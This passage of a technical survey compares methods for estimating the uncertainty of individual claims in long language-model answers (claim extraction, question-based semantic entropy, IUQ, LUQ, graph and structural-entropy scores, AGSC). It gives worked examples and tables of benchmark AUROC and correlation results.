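Extraction can also change the text's meaning. Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify, their method for extracting claims with a language model, with three earlier methods of this kind, VeriScore, SAFE and DnD. They applied all four to 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot assistant, then used GPT-4o to check whether each claim followed from the text and whether the claims covered the text's verifiable details.

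| Method | Claims judged | Claims that follow from the text | Verifiable details covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |

VeriScore's claims were almost all faithful to the text, but it missed 44% of the verifiable details, which would receive no uncertainty score. DnD missed only 8%, but about one in nine of its claims did not follow from the text, so their scores would measure uncertainty about something that was not in the original answer. These percentages depend on GPT-4o's labels, which matched the researchers' own on 75 of 80 claims.

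A claim can also follow from the text but omit context it needs. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a sentence describes a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. The extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations." If he opposes regulation in other fields, a fact-checker could find good evidence against the claim even though the original sentence is true.

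To measure this, they added the missing context to each claim and searched for evidence on both versions. For about a fifth of the claims from each method, the added context changed the verdict or the evidence needed to support it. The experiment tested fact-checking with a search engine, but missing context would harm questions too. A question about what John Smith thinks of regulation could produce varied answers simply because it does not specify the field.

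Farquhar and colleagues reduce this risk by including the preceding text in the prompts for writing and answering the questions. That text identifies the person, place or period a question concerns, but any mistake in it can influence the new answers.

### Three ways to score a claim

Bakman and colleagues studied how to apply uncertainty methods designed for short answers to the claims in a long one. They compared three strategies:

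- Naive application pairs the claim with the original request, such as "Tell me a bio of Andrew Shue."
- Question generation pairs the claim with a question written for it.
- Question-answer generation has the model answer that question afresh and scores the new answer. If the new answer does not mean the same as the claim, the claim receives a very high uncertainty score.

Naive application of semantic entropy gives every claim in a biography the same score, the one for the whole answer. Question generation gives each claim its own score, but that score ignores what the claim states. Question-answer generation takes the claim into account by checking whether the new answer agrees with it. It would catch a model that consistently answers "Huber" when its biography names Weiss.

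Bakman and colleagues tested the strategies with Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, using 50 requests for biographies and 50 questions about other topics. The answers contained between 1,049 and 1,780 claims, depending on the model and dataset. The researchers ran the extraction twice because the first pass often left several facts in one sentence.

The question-answer generation strategy generally had the best prediction-rejection ratio across the uncertainty methods, and naive application generally had the worst. Five questions per claim nearly always gave better results than one, and averaging their scores worked better overall than taking the lowest or highest. This supports Farquhar and colleagues' decision to average over several questions. Even with these strategies, the methods did noticeably worse than they did on short trivia questions.

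The check for agreement can assign high uncertainty to a true claim when a question has several right answers. For example, the true claim that Katherine Ryan is an actor receives a very high uncertainty score if the model answers "comedian" when asked for her profession. Dividing the text into very small claims, as Bakman and colleagues do, probably makes such mismatches more common.

### Facts invented to fit earlier mistakes

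Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) argue in *IUQ* that models invent facts to stay consistent with what they have already written. Different samples can then contain similar false stories, so comparing them may reveal little disagreement.

In one example from Fan and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B wrote a biography of Rory Byrne, an engineer and car designer. It described him as an Irish architect and credited him with a firm, a landmark building and two awards to match. All 11 claims in the biography were wrong. Three of the model's five biographies nevertheless supported the claim that he was an architect. When they asked separately for his profession, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice.

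Their method, Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification (IUQ), asks up to three questions about each claim in a separate session, without the long text. The model gives several answers to each question. It then estimates, as a percentage, how far the answers contradict the claim and the claims before it. The faithfulness of a claim is one minus the average contradiction:

F(claim) = 1 − (1/q) Σ X, summed over the q questions about the claim

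Here X is the estimated contradiction for one question, from 0 to 1. For the claim that Byrne was an architect, the model rated the contradiction at 0.5 for the answer "architect" and at 1 for each of the two "civil engineer" answers. The faithfulness was therefore 1 − 2.5/3, or 0.17. The 0.5 is odd because "architect" agrees with the claim, which suggests that the model's estimates of contradiction are unreliable.

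Average faithfulness ranged from 0.68 for a Mistral model to 0.93 for GPT-4o on biographies, and from 0.91 to 0.97 on questions about better-known topics. Models therefore often contradict their own biographies when asked about the same facts separately. However, a model that guessed every fact independently would also contradict itself, so these results do not prove that earlier text caused the inventions.

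Fan and colleagues tested their explanation by comparing the new answers with later claims instead of earlier ones. If invented claims depend on what came before, the later claims should be less useful. This change lowered the AUROC for all six models on biographies, by 0.010 to 0.035, and for five of the six on the other topics.

Only the set of earlier claims includes the claim under test, so the lower AUROC with later claims could come from losing the direct comparison with that claim. A stronger test would change an early claim, such as the person's profession, and check whether the later claims change with it.

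IUQ's final score combines faithfulness with the share of sampled biographies that support the claim. Low faithfulness also raises the uncertainty of later claims, though this effect fades as the text continues. Taken literally, the published formula assigns less uncertainty to claims with less support, which contradicts the paper's description of the score. IUQ's mean AUROC over six models was 0.864 on biographies and 0.740 on the other topics, compared with 0.833 and 0.723 for the share of supporting samples alone.

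Most of IUQ's performance therefore comes from comparing claims with the other samples, and the questions add a little. A separate score based only on the token probabilities of the short answers had a mean AUROC of 0.705 on biographies and 0.600 on the other topics. IUQ also uses about 47% more tokens than a method that only compares claims with samples, mostly to check for contradictions.

Answers to separate questions can still share the original mistake. When Fan and colleagues asked which award Byrne had received, two answers named the Royal Gold Medal and one named the RIAI Gold Medal, both of which are for architecture. The biography had credited him with a President's Award. The model detected little contradiction, since one person can win several awards, and the claim's faithfulness was 0.72. Semantic entropy over the three answers and the biography's claim would be 1.04, which correctly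 indicates doubt, but it would be just as high for an architect who had won all three awards.

### Sampling from just before a name or date

Another way to keep the topic constant is to stop the text just before a particular fact and have the model continue from there. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) used this version of semantic entropy as a baseline for scoring entities, meaning specific details such as names, dates and citations. For each entity, the model wrote ten short continuations of all the text before it, and GPT-4.1 grouped them by bidirectional entailment.

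This avoids claim extraction and question writing, but it controls the topic less tightly than a question does, since "She was born in" can lead to a city or a year. The continuations could also be up to twice as long as the original entity, which leaves room for extra details that split the clusters. And they depend on the earlier text, so an invented profession could lead to the same invented employer every time.

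Obeso and colleagues' method is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal states as it writes. They compared it with semantic entropy, perplexity and token entropy. Perplexity reflects how improbable the chosen token was, and token entropy reflects how widely the probability was spread over possible next tokens. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B, then for Llama-3.3-70B. LongFact and HealthBench, a set of medical questions, require long answers, while TriviaQA requires short ones.

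| Method | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.91 / 0.81 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.64 | 0.90 / 0.81 |
| Token entropy | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.67 / 0.65 | 0.94 / 0.84 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.95 |

On long answers, semantic entropy did no better than the token measures overall, although it needed ten extra continuations for every entity. Its AUROC was also 0.10 to 0.26 lower than on TriviaQA. Part of that drop may come from how Obeso and colleagues chose the trivia questions. They kept only those that a model answered correctly all five times or wrongly all five times. This removed the borderline cases, which are probably the hardest to rank.

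The labels for the long answers are noisy. Claude 4 Sonnet checked the entities with a web search, and a human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In a separate test with deliberately inserted errors, the labelling process caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details. Such mistakes can lower the measured AUROC of every method. They may affect the researchers' probes less, because the probes were trained on labels from the same process. But when Claude Opus 4 relabelled 224 answers, the probes' AUROC rose slightly, so their advantage does not seem to depend on patterns specific to one model's labels.

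Obeso and colleagues did not test semantic entropy with questions written for each claim, so their results are evidence against sampling from a fixed point in the text but don't show whether well-chosen questions would have done better on the same answers.

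## Checking each claim against the other samples

To write questions or continuations, the model must generate new text for every claim. But the original samples already contain evidence about each claim, even when no two samples have the same overall meaning. If nine other sampled biographies of a chemist give Vienna as her birthplace, they support the claim that she was born there, even if they differ about the rest of her life.

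The method tests whether another sample entails the claim, but not the reverse, so a sample that contains the claim passes even if it also contains twenty other facts. Whole samples don't have to match, and the method forms no clusters.

### One-way support

For a claim c in one answer and m other samples r₁ to r_m, the score is the average probability that a sample entails the claim:

Support(c) = (1/m) Σ P(r_j entails c), summed over the m other samples

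An NLI model supplies each probability. Support runs from 0 to 1, and one minus the support serves as the claim's uncertainty.

Suppose a model writes three short biographies of the same chemist. In biography A, she was born in Vienna, studied under Weiss and first taught in Prague. Biography B has the same birthplace and first post, but her supervisor is Huber. In biography C, she was also born in Vienna, but her supervisor is Lang, and the text omits her first post and adds a medal. No biography entails another, so each forms its own cluster, and discrete semantic entropy is at its maximum of log 3, or 1.10. The table shows the support for each of A's claims, assuming the NLI model is always right and certain.

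| Claim in A | Biography B | Biography C | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Vienna | entails it | entails it | 1.0 |
| Studied under Weiss | contradicts it | contradicts it | 0.0 |
| First taught in Prague | entails it | omits it | 0.5 |

The entropy shows only that the biographies differ, while the support scores point to the supervisor as the doubtful claim.

Adding more claims to an answer does not change the support for the claims already there. In the earlier model with two versions of each claim, the common version appears in 94.7% of samples, so its expected support is 0.947 and the rare version's is 0.053, whether the answer has one claim or 50. Like semantic entropy, support does not detect repeated errors, because a false claim that appears in every sample gets full support.

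### SelfCheckGPT and LUQ

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) applies this idea to sentences. Its NLI version compares each sentence of one answer with the other samples and scores it by the probability that they contradict it.

Zhang and colleagues developed LUQ from this method in 2024. One of their examples is a set of answers about the pharaoh Ramesses IV. Most samples agree that he was the third pharaoh of the 20th Dynasty, but they give different dates for his reign. LUQ calculates the support that a sample r′ gives to a sentence s from the NLI model's raw scores for entailment and contradiction, l_e and l_c:

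P(entail | s, r′) = exp(l_e) / (exp(l_e) + exp(l_c))

It averages this over all sentences in an answer and all other samples to get the confidence C(r) in that answer. Each of the n + 1 answers takes a turn as the one under test, and the final uncertainty is the average of 1 − C(r):

U(x) = (1/(n + 1)) Σ (1 − C(r)), summed over the n + 1 answers r

Zhang and colleagues say they score entailment instead of contradiction because a sample that does not contradict a sentence may be irrelevant to it. But their formula leaves out the neutral class, so the entailment and contradiction probabilities always add up to 1, and either one would produce the same ranking.

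Sentences are a coarse unit for this test. If a sentence gives both a birthplace and a supervisor, a sample that agrees only on the birthplace does not entail the whole sentence. A variant called LUQ-Atomic therefore has ChatGPT split each answer into claims first, which improved the whole-answer results for all six models tested. Zhang and colleagues caution that their grading procedure also used ChatGPT to split the answers, which may have favoured this variant.

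### Where the correct labels come from

Most tests of these methods use FActScore, a dataset and grading procedure that Min and colleagues published in 2023. The dataset lists 500 people who have Wikipedia articles, from very obscure to very well known. To grade a biography, a language model splits it into claims and checks each one against the person's article. Zhang and colleagues had three annotators grade 50 biographies by hand, and their scores had a correlation of 0.88 with FActScore's.

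Bouchard and colleagues used this procedure for the broadest comparison of claim-level methods. They gave five models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Maverick) the 500 biography prompts and 400 new prompts asking for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains (100 each). For every prompt, each model wrote one answer to evaluate and ten more samples.

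The biographies averaged 80 to 96 words and 22 to 24 claims, depending on the model. The other answers averaged 132 to 156 words and 25 to 32 claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash extracted the claims and graded them against Wikipedia, and the researchers left out those it classified as subjective. It graded between 65% and 79% of the remaining claims as correct.

The extraction and grading were fairly reliable. Two of the researchers read 410 extracted claims and found one that misrepresented the answer, 13 that needed more context, and three omissions. When GPT-4o regraded a sample of claims from four of the models, it agreed with Gemini on 89% to 92% of them.

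Agreement between graders does not rule out a bias in the instructions they share. The grading prompt tells them to reject any claim that the article contradicts or does not contain, so a true but obscure fact can count as an error. For the science and geography prompts, Bouchard and colleagues chose the topics with the longest articles, which should reduce this problem but limits the test to well-documented subjects.

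### Matching claims with claims

An NLI model may overlook a supporting phrase in a long sample. To avoid this, one can split the other samples too, compare the claim with each piece, and keep the best match:

Match(c) = (1/m) Σ max P(c′ entails c), with the maximum over the pieces c′ of each sample

Zhang and colleagues tested this with sentences, under the name LUQ-Pair, and found small improvements in their whole-answer results. The number of comparisons rises quickly as the pieces get smaller. With 25 claims per answer and ten samples, matching claims with claims takes 10 × 25 × 25 = 6,250 comparisons, against 250 for comparing each claim with whole samples. Bouchard and colleagues considered this too much computation and tested only sentences.

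Matching did not help in their experiments. On biographies, the best matching score had an AUROC 0.02 to 0.08 lower than the best score that compared sentences with whole samples. On science and geography, its AUROC ranged from 0.02 lower to 0.01 higher. Their answers were much shorter than those in the LUQ experiments, so the NLI model had less text to search. Matching can also miss support spread over two sentences. If one names the supervisor and the next names the university, neither alone entails a claim that contains both.

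Taking the best match works especially badly with a score that only checks for contradictions. Almost every sample contains at least one sentence unrelated to the claim, and an unrelated sentence does not contradict it, so nearly every claim gets a perfect score whether or not it is true. On science and geography, this version had an AUROC of 0.48 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

### What a graph adds to a count

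If a program records only whether each sample supports a claim, the claim's support is the number of samples that support it. Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, try to get more information from the same yes-or-no judgements.

They have a language model extract claims from five samples and merge them into one list without repeats. The model then judges which samples support which claims. The result is a graph whose nodes are claims and samples, with a link wherever a sample supports a claim. The number of links at a claim is the ordinary count. Jiang and colleagues compared it with several measures of how central a claim is in the graph, and closeness did best. In a connected graph with N nodes, where d(c, u) is the number of links on the shortest path from claim c to node u:

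Closeness(c) = (N − 1) / Σ d(c, u), summed over all other nodes u

For example, suppose sample 1 contains the birthplace, supervisor, first post and medal. Samples 2 and 3 contain the first three, and sample 4 contains only the birthplace and the fact that the chemist played the violin. With four samples and five claims, N is 9.

| Claim | Supporting samples | Count | Sum of distances | Closeness |
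|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birthplace | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 12 | 0.67 |
| Supervisor | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 16 | 0.50 |
| First post | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 16 | 0.50 |
| Medal | 1 | 1 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Violin | 4 | 1 | 24 | 0.33 |

The medal and the violin each appear in one sample, so counting samples gives them the same score. Closeness ranks the medal higher because its sample also mentions the supervisor and first post, which appear in other samples too. This ranking makes sense if a sample that is right about common facts is more likely to be right about rare ones. In Jiang and colleagues' graphs, false claims tended to lie farther from other claims. But closeness also favours claims from samples that contain more of the listed claims, which is not evidence that those claims are true.

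Jiang and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B on 100 people from FActScore and 100 subjects from PopQA, a question set they adapted to ask for paragraphs. The count had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.85, and closeness centrality scored 0.02 to 0.06 higher. Two of the other graph measures, betweenness and eigenvector centrality, did worse than the count in every test.

Much of the gain probably comes from breaking ties. With five samples, the count has at most six possible values, so many claims share the same score. For all three models and both datasets, closeness helped more with five samples than with ten, where ties are less common. Adding the model's stated confidence to the count, which also breaks ties, raised AUROC in 10 of the 12 tests, though closeness still performed better.

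Bouchard and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their basic support score averages probabilities instead of counting yes-or-no judgements, so it produces few ties. The best graph measure had a higher AUROC than the best support score in eight of ten combinations of model and dataset, but never by more than 0.01.

### SeSE on long answers

Zhao and colleagues use the same kind of graph in SeSE, their 2025 method based on structural entropy. They extract claims only from the answer generated at temperature 0 and link them to ten samples. An algorithm then arranges the nodes in a tree of nested groups, choosing groups that make a random walk through the graph easier to describe. A claim's uncertainty is a sum over the groups on the path from the root of the tree to that claim:

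U(c) = − Σ (g / V) log₂ (v / v_parent)

Here g is the number of links entering a group from outside, and v is the total number of links at the group's nodes. v_parent and V are the same total for the next larger group and for the whole graph, respectively. According to Zhao and colleagues, claims in densely connected parts of the graph receive low uncertainty, and those on the periphery receive high uncertainty.

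The formula does not guarantee that better-supported claims get lower uncertainty scores. If the tree has only one level, a claim with d supporting samples scores −(d/V) log₂ (d/V), which increases with d for any realistic graph. With V = 240, a claim that all ten samples support scores 0.19 bits and a claim that one sample supports scores 0.03, so the better-supported claim appears more uncertain. A deeper tree adds terms for the groups a claim belongs to. These terms can reverse the order, so the method depends on how the algorithm forms the groups.

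SeSE ranked the claims well, with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.86 on 7,407 claims by DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, again from FActScore and PopQA prompts. An adapted version of discrete semantic entropy scored 0.78 to 0.85, and SelfCheckGPT only 0.61 to 0.65. SelfCheckGPT's result is surprisingly low, since Jiang and colleagues obtained 0.74 to 0.85 on the same two datasets by counting supporting samples. The models differ, but a gap this large suggests that the two groups implemented the baseline differently. Zhao and colleagues did not report results for closeness, so it is unclear whether the tree improves on simpler graph measures.

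### When the other samples are silent

Biography C omits the chemist's first teaching post. The model may have been uncertain about it, or it may have run out of space. In either case, the support score counts the omission as a lack of support, just as it counts a contradiction.

That can penalise a knowledgeable model. The model in the earlier example that knows 40 facts and states ten at random is always right, but each claim appears in only a quarter of the other samples, so its expected support is 0.25. The model that always covers the same ten topics and guesses between two versions of each claim has an expected support of 0.5, although half of its claims are wrong.

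Two other scores penalize a claim less when a sample doesn't mention it. Non-contradiction, one minus the probability that the sample contradicts the claim, counts a sample that omits the claim as full agreement. It would give the knowledgeable model 1 and the guessing model 0.5, which is the correct order. But an invented medal that no other sample mentions would also score 1.

LUQ's formula removes the neutral class and compares only entailment with contradiction. A sample that doesn't mention the claim still contributes a number to the average, and that number can be almost arbitrary. Suppose the NLI model gives a sample a 98% probability of being neutral. The sample contributes 0.75 if the remaining 2% splits into 1.5% entailment and 0.5% contradiction, and 0.25 if the split is reversed.

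Bouchard and colleagues compared all three scores and found that plain entailment did best for all five models on both datasets. The table shows the average AUROC over the models.

| Score | Effect of a silent sample | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | counts as no support | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Entailment against contradiction | depends on small remainders | 0.74 | 0.67 |
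| Non-contradiction | counts as full support | 0.69 | 0.64 |

In these data, a claim's absence from the other samples is useful evidence that it is false, probably because models often repeat well-known facts but rarely repeat invented details. The grading may exaggerate the advantage of using this evidence, though. Minor true facts are less likely to appear in either the other samples or Wikipedia, and the grading prompt counts a claim as false if it is missing from the Wikipedia article. Checking the claims against a wider range of sources would show how much of the advantage remains.

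The prompt also affects how to interpret a sample that leaves something out. Zhang and colleagues asked for biographies that cover birth, education, career milestones and awards. If a sample omits the person's education after a prompt like that, the model's uncertainty is a more plausible explanation than it would be after "Tell me about this chemist."

### Separating doubt from irrelevance

Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AGSC*, try to distinguish the two kinds of silence automatically. They compare each sentence of an answer with four other samples and average the NLI probabilities. If "neutral" has the highest average, they calculate the gap between the other two:

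Gap = |average P(entailment) − average P(contradiction)|

If the gap is above 0.1, the method splits the sentence into claims and checks each one. Otherwise it treats the sentence as irrelevant and skips it.

The examples come from answers about the film *Black Swan*. One sentence names Darren Aronofsky as director and as co-writer with Mark Heyman. Another sample lists a different set of co-writers that also includes Heyman. The method splits the sentence into claims and finds support for Aronofsky as director and Heyman as writer, but not for Aronofsky as writer. It skips a closing remark that calls the film a dark exploration of perfection, because it is an opinion.

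Between 40% and 70% of sentences were neutral, so this decision matters a great deal. Luo and colleagues measured the correlation between each answer's average uncertainty and its factual accuracy, where −1 is ideal. For biographies by GPT-4.1-mini, their method's correlation was −0.71, compared with −0.57 for LUQ-Atomic. Without the adaptive step, it weakened to −0.51. The method also took about 60% less time than LUQ-Atomic because it split far fewer sentences. On LongFact, which covers more varied topics, the correlation for the same model was only −0.37, compared with −0.33 for LUQ-Atomic.

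The gap can be small for reasons other than irrelevance. Suppose one of four samples supports a sentence about the supervisor, one contradicts it and two omit the subject. The averages are 0.25 for entailment, 0.25 for contradiction and 0.5 for neutral, so the gap is zero and the method skips the sentence even though the samples disagree about it. A sentence about an invented medal that no other sample mentions also has a gap near zero. Luo and colleagues acknowledge a related failure in medical and legal texts, where a general NLI model may label a contradiction as neutral, so that the method skips an invented claim.

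AGSC also groups sentences by theme, to stop minor topics from distorting the score. Each sentence can belong partly to several themes, and its memberships add to one. The published formula averages the uncertainty within each theme and then weights the themes by their total membership. The memberships cancel, leaving the plain average over all sentences and claims that the method kept. Yet removing the themes weakened the reported LongFact correlation from −0.37 to −0.20, so the code probably differs from the formula.

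### Accuracy, calibration and cost

The table summarises Bouchard and colleagues' results for single claims. Each AUROC range covers the five models, using the best-performing score of each type for each model. This slightly favours the graph and question methods, because they had five variants each and direct support had three. The last column gives the extra model calls for an answer with 25 claims.

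| Method | AUROC, biographies | AUROC, science and geography | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim against whole samples | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 | 11 |
| Graph | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 | about 31 |
| Questions about the claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 | 176 |

Comparing claims with whole samples is therefore almost as accurate as the best graph measure and takes much less computation than the graph or question method. It needs ten samples and one call to extract the claims. The graph method also has to extract and merge claims from every sample, and it makes about three times as many NLI comparisons. The question method needs a question and six answers for each claim. Asking the model how confident it was in a claim gave an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.69, which was better than the question method for all five models on science and geography.

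Fewer samples would be enough for direct support. Going from one sample to three raised AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07, but samples beyond the fifth usually added less than 0.01. Jiang and colleagues' yes-or-no count still gained 0.02 to 0.03 between five and ten samples, probably because extra samples reduce the number of ties. SeSE worked best with nine or ten samples.

Support scores can rank claims well without being accurate probabilities, so a score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean the claim has an 80% chance of being true. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch by grouping claims with similar scores and averaging the gap between each group's mean score and its share of correct claims. For direct entailment, the error was 0.10 to 0.15 on biographies and 0.14 to 0.17 on science and geography.

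Some graph measures had calibration errors of about 0.6 to 0.8. PageRank, for example, divides a total of 1 among all the nodes, so every claim scores close to zero, and its calibration error is nearly equal to the share of claims that are correct. The raw values are therefore useless as probabilities, although they can still rank claims well.

Bouchard and colleagues also tested whether a cut-off chosen on one dataset works on the other, using Llama 4's answers. They measured success with F1, which combines the share of accepted claims that are correct with the share of correct claims accepted. For direct entailment, F1 on biographies fell only from 0.840 to 0.812 when the cut-off came from the science and geography data. But 69% of the biography claims were correct, so accepting every claim would score about 0.81. On science and geography, accepting every claim would score about 0.85, and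 even the cut-offs tuned on that dataset reached only 0.84. The small losses are therefore weak evidence that a cut-off chosen on one dataset is useful on another.

### Why the question method did worse than before

Farquhar and colleagues' question-based semantic entropy clearly beat its baselines on 21 biographies. Bouchard and colleagues' version had an AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.63 on biographies and 0.54 to 0.57 on science and geography. They attribute these low scores mainly to very small claims, which often lack a question with one right answer. Their biographies contained about 23 claims in fewer than 100 words, while Farquhar and colleagues' averaged seven claims in about 70 words.

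The two versions differ in other ways that probably matter. Bouchard and colleagues used one question per claim instead of six, and Bakman and colleagues' results suggest this lowered the scores. Bouchard and colleagues also left the original claim out of the comparison, so a claim still got full confidence if the new answers consistently contradicted it.

Farquhar and colleagues' baselines also did not include support from other complete biographies, so their result does not conflict with the finding that direct support works better. A fairer test would apply the original procedure, with its larger claims and six questions, to the same answers as direct support. The original procedure needs 18 new answers per claim, so it would have to perform considerably better to justify the extra computation.

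## From claim scores back to a score for the whole answer

Claim scores show a reader which statements to check, but some decisions apply to the whole answer. A program that has to refuse a request, pass it to a stronger model or choose the best of several answers needs a single score for each answer.

Bakman and colleagues consider a single score for a long response impractical and undesirable because it doesn't show which claims are correct. That is a good reason not to give readers only a single score, but the score may still be useful for deciding whether to refuse to answer or for choosing between responses.

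Zhang and colleagues tested LUQ, an uncertainty score that averages support over sentences, on biographies. When each of five models declined the 15% of requests with the highest uncertainty, the average accuracy of the remaining biographies rose by 5.0 to 7.2 percentage points. These figures imply that the declined biographies were only about 8% to 30% correct, depending on the model, compared with 43% to 68% for all biographies.

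They also had three models write about each person and kept the biography with the lowest uncertainty. With Tulu 2, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Vicuna, this raised average accuracy to 52.8%, from 47.2% for the best single model. With GPT-3.5 in place of Tulu 2, the gain was only 0.1 points, because GPT-3.5 was much stronger than the other two and supplied 92% of the chosen biographies. Choosing by one whole-answer measure instead gave an average accuracy of 43.4%, worse than using Tulu 2 every time.

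### What the number should mean

A whole-answer score can describe the expected share of false claims, the chance that the answer contains any false claim, or the risk of its most doubtful claim. If an answer has k claims and claim i is true with probability pᵢ, these are:

Expected share false = (1/k) Σ (1 − pᵢ), summed over the k claims

Chance of any false claim = 1 − p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k, if errors are independent

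Risk of the worst claim = the largest value of 1 − pᵢ

The table compares two answers with 25 claims each. In the first, every claim is 98% likely to be true. In the second, 24 claims are certain to be true and one is 50% likely to be.

| Meaning of the score | 25 claims at 98% | 24 certain claims, one at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected share false | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of any false claim | 40% | 50% |
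| Risk of the worst claim | 2% | 50% |

The expected share of false claims suits background reading, the chance of any error suits drug instructions, and the worst claim matters most to an editor who has time to check only one statement. Length also affects these measures differently. If an answer has 50 claims instead of 25, each 98% likely to be true, the expected share of false claims stays at 2%, but the chance of at least one error rises to 64%.

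The choice can change which model looks better. In OpenAI's factuality chart for GPT-5, which covers real ChatGPT conversations with web browsing, o3 had a slightly lower rate of incorrect claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%), but more of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim (22.0% against 20.6%). The differences are small and may be due to chance. The second measure also depends on what counts as major. If errors occurred independently at o3's rate, about 70% of its responses would contain at least one error of any size.

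### When errors occur together

Dependence between claims can greatly change the chance that an answer contains any error, as the table shows for 25 claims that are each 98% likely to be true. It doesn't change the expected share of false claims, because that is the average of the claims' individual probabilities of being false.

| How errors occur | Expected share false | Chance of any false claim | Average number of false claims when there is an error |
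|---|---|---|---|
| Never together | 2% | 50% | 1 |
| Independently | 2% | 40% | 1.3 |
| In five groups of five | 2% | 10% | 5.2 |
| All together | 2% | 2% | 25 |

When errors occur together, fewer answers contain a mistake, but those answers contain many more mistakes on average. Even if we don't know how the errors depend on one another, the chance that an answer contains at least one error must lie between the risk of its riskiest claim and the sum of all the risks, which here means between 2% and 50%.

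Real answers probably fall between the extremes. The biography in which an engineer became an architect shows how one mistake can lead to many others. But Fan and colleagues found that faithfulness, the agreement between a model's claims and its separate answers to questions, varied more within biographies than within answers on popular topics. They take this as a sign that models mix facts they know with invented ones, so an average over the claims can hide a few serious errors among many correct statements.

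The estimated chance of at least one error is also very sensitive to badly calibrated scores. Suppose 25 independent claims are each 98% likely to be true, but each scores only 0.90. Averaging the scores gives an estimate that 10% of the claims are false, instead of 2%. Multiplying them gives a 93% chance of at least one error, instead of 40%. Support scores have calibration errors of about this size, so they are better suited to ranking answers than to estimating the chance of an error. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains models to state a confidence for each claim that matches how often such claims are correct.

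### Whole answers against averaged claims

Bouchard and colleagues compared whole-answer scores with averages of claim scores on the same answers. They measured each score's correlation with the share of an answer's claims that were correct. They reversed semantic entropy so that higher values mean more confidence, so the ideal correlation is 1 for every score.

One of the whole-answer scores was BERTScore, which compares two texts token by token. It gives each token an embedding that reflects its context and matches it with the most similar token in the other text. Averaging these similarities over the tokens in the first text gives the precision P, and over those in the second gives the recall R. The score is 2PR / (P + R). Two biographies that share most of their content therefore score highly even if they differ on some facts.

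The table gives the range of correlations over the five models. The last two rows use new answers to a question about each claim.

| Score | Compared text | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | whole answers | 0.31 to 0.47 | −0.05 to 0.31 |
| BERTScore | whole answers | 0.54 to 0.67 | −0.22 to 0.21 |
| Non-contradiction | whole answers | 0.18 to 0.45 | 0.24 to 0.62 |
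| Support (entailment) | claims, averaged | 0.56 to 0.73 | 0.09 to 0.50 |
| Non-contradiction | claims, averaged | 0.36 to 0.56 | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Semantic entropy | answers about claims, averaged | 0.37 to 0.56 | 0.15 to 0.45 |
| Non-contradiction | answers about claims, averaged | 0.36 to 0.61 | 0.37 to 0.61 |

On biographies, the mean correlation with accuracy was 0.37 for whole-answer semantic entropy and 0.67 for averaged support. Squaring these gives the share of the variation in accuracy that a linear fit to each score would explain, about 14% and 45%. With 500 biographies per model, a correlation near 0.37 has a margin of error of about ±0.08, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

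BERTScore did much better than semantic entropy on biographies, although it also compares whole answers. It came within 0.01 of averaged support for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and trailed it by 0.12 to 0.15 for the other three models. Much of semantic entropy's shortfall on these texts therefore seems to come from sorting answers into "same" and "different", which discards partial agreement.

The ranking changed on science and geography. For four of the five models, semantic entropy's correlation was between −0.05 and 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero with 400 answers. BERTScore did no better on average. Averaged support also weakened, and whole-answer non-contradiction beat it for every model, so a claim-based score is not always better.

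Comparing claims still helped with the same measure. Non-contradiction had a higher correlation for claims than for whole answers in nine of ten model-dataset combinations. Semantic entropy did better in all ten when Bouchard and colleagues applied it to questions about the claims, though this required many more model calls.

Support may have fallen so far because the prompts asked for some facts about a topic, which meant that average support partly measured how many facts the model had to choose from. Non-contradiction does not penalise omissions, which would explain why it held up better.

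A score can also be good at ranking answers but bad at finding false claims. On science and geography, non-contradiction between answers to questions had an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.59 for single claims, yet it had the highest answer-level correlation for three of the five models. A score that gave every claim in an answer the same value could rank the answers perfectly and still not show which claims were false. Averaging claim scores also cancels errors that vary from claim to claim, but not errors that affect a whole answer, such as low support because the model had many facts to choose from.

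### Where the remaining signal comes from

Semantic entropy did better on long texts in earlier experiments. For the three open models in Zhang and colleagues' 2024 experiments (Yi, Tulu 2 and Vicuna), its correlation with the accuracy of biographies was −0.51 to −0.59, where −1 is ideal, while LUQ's was −0.72 to −0.78. On Yi's descriptions of diseases, the correlation was −0.53 for semantic entropy and −0.71 for LUQ.

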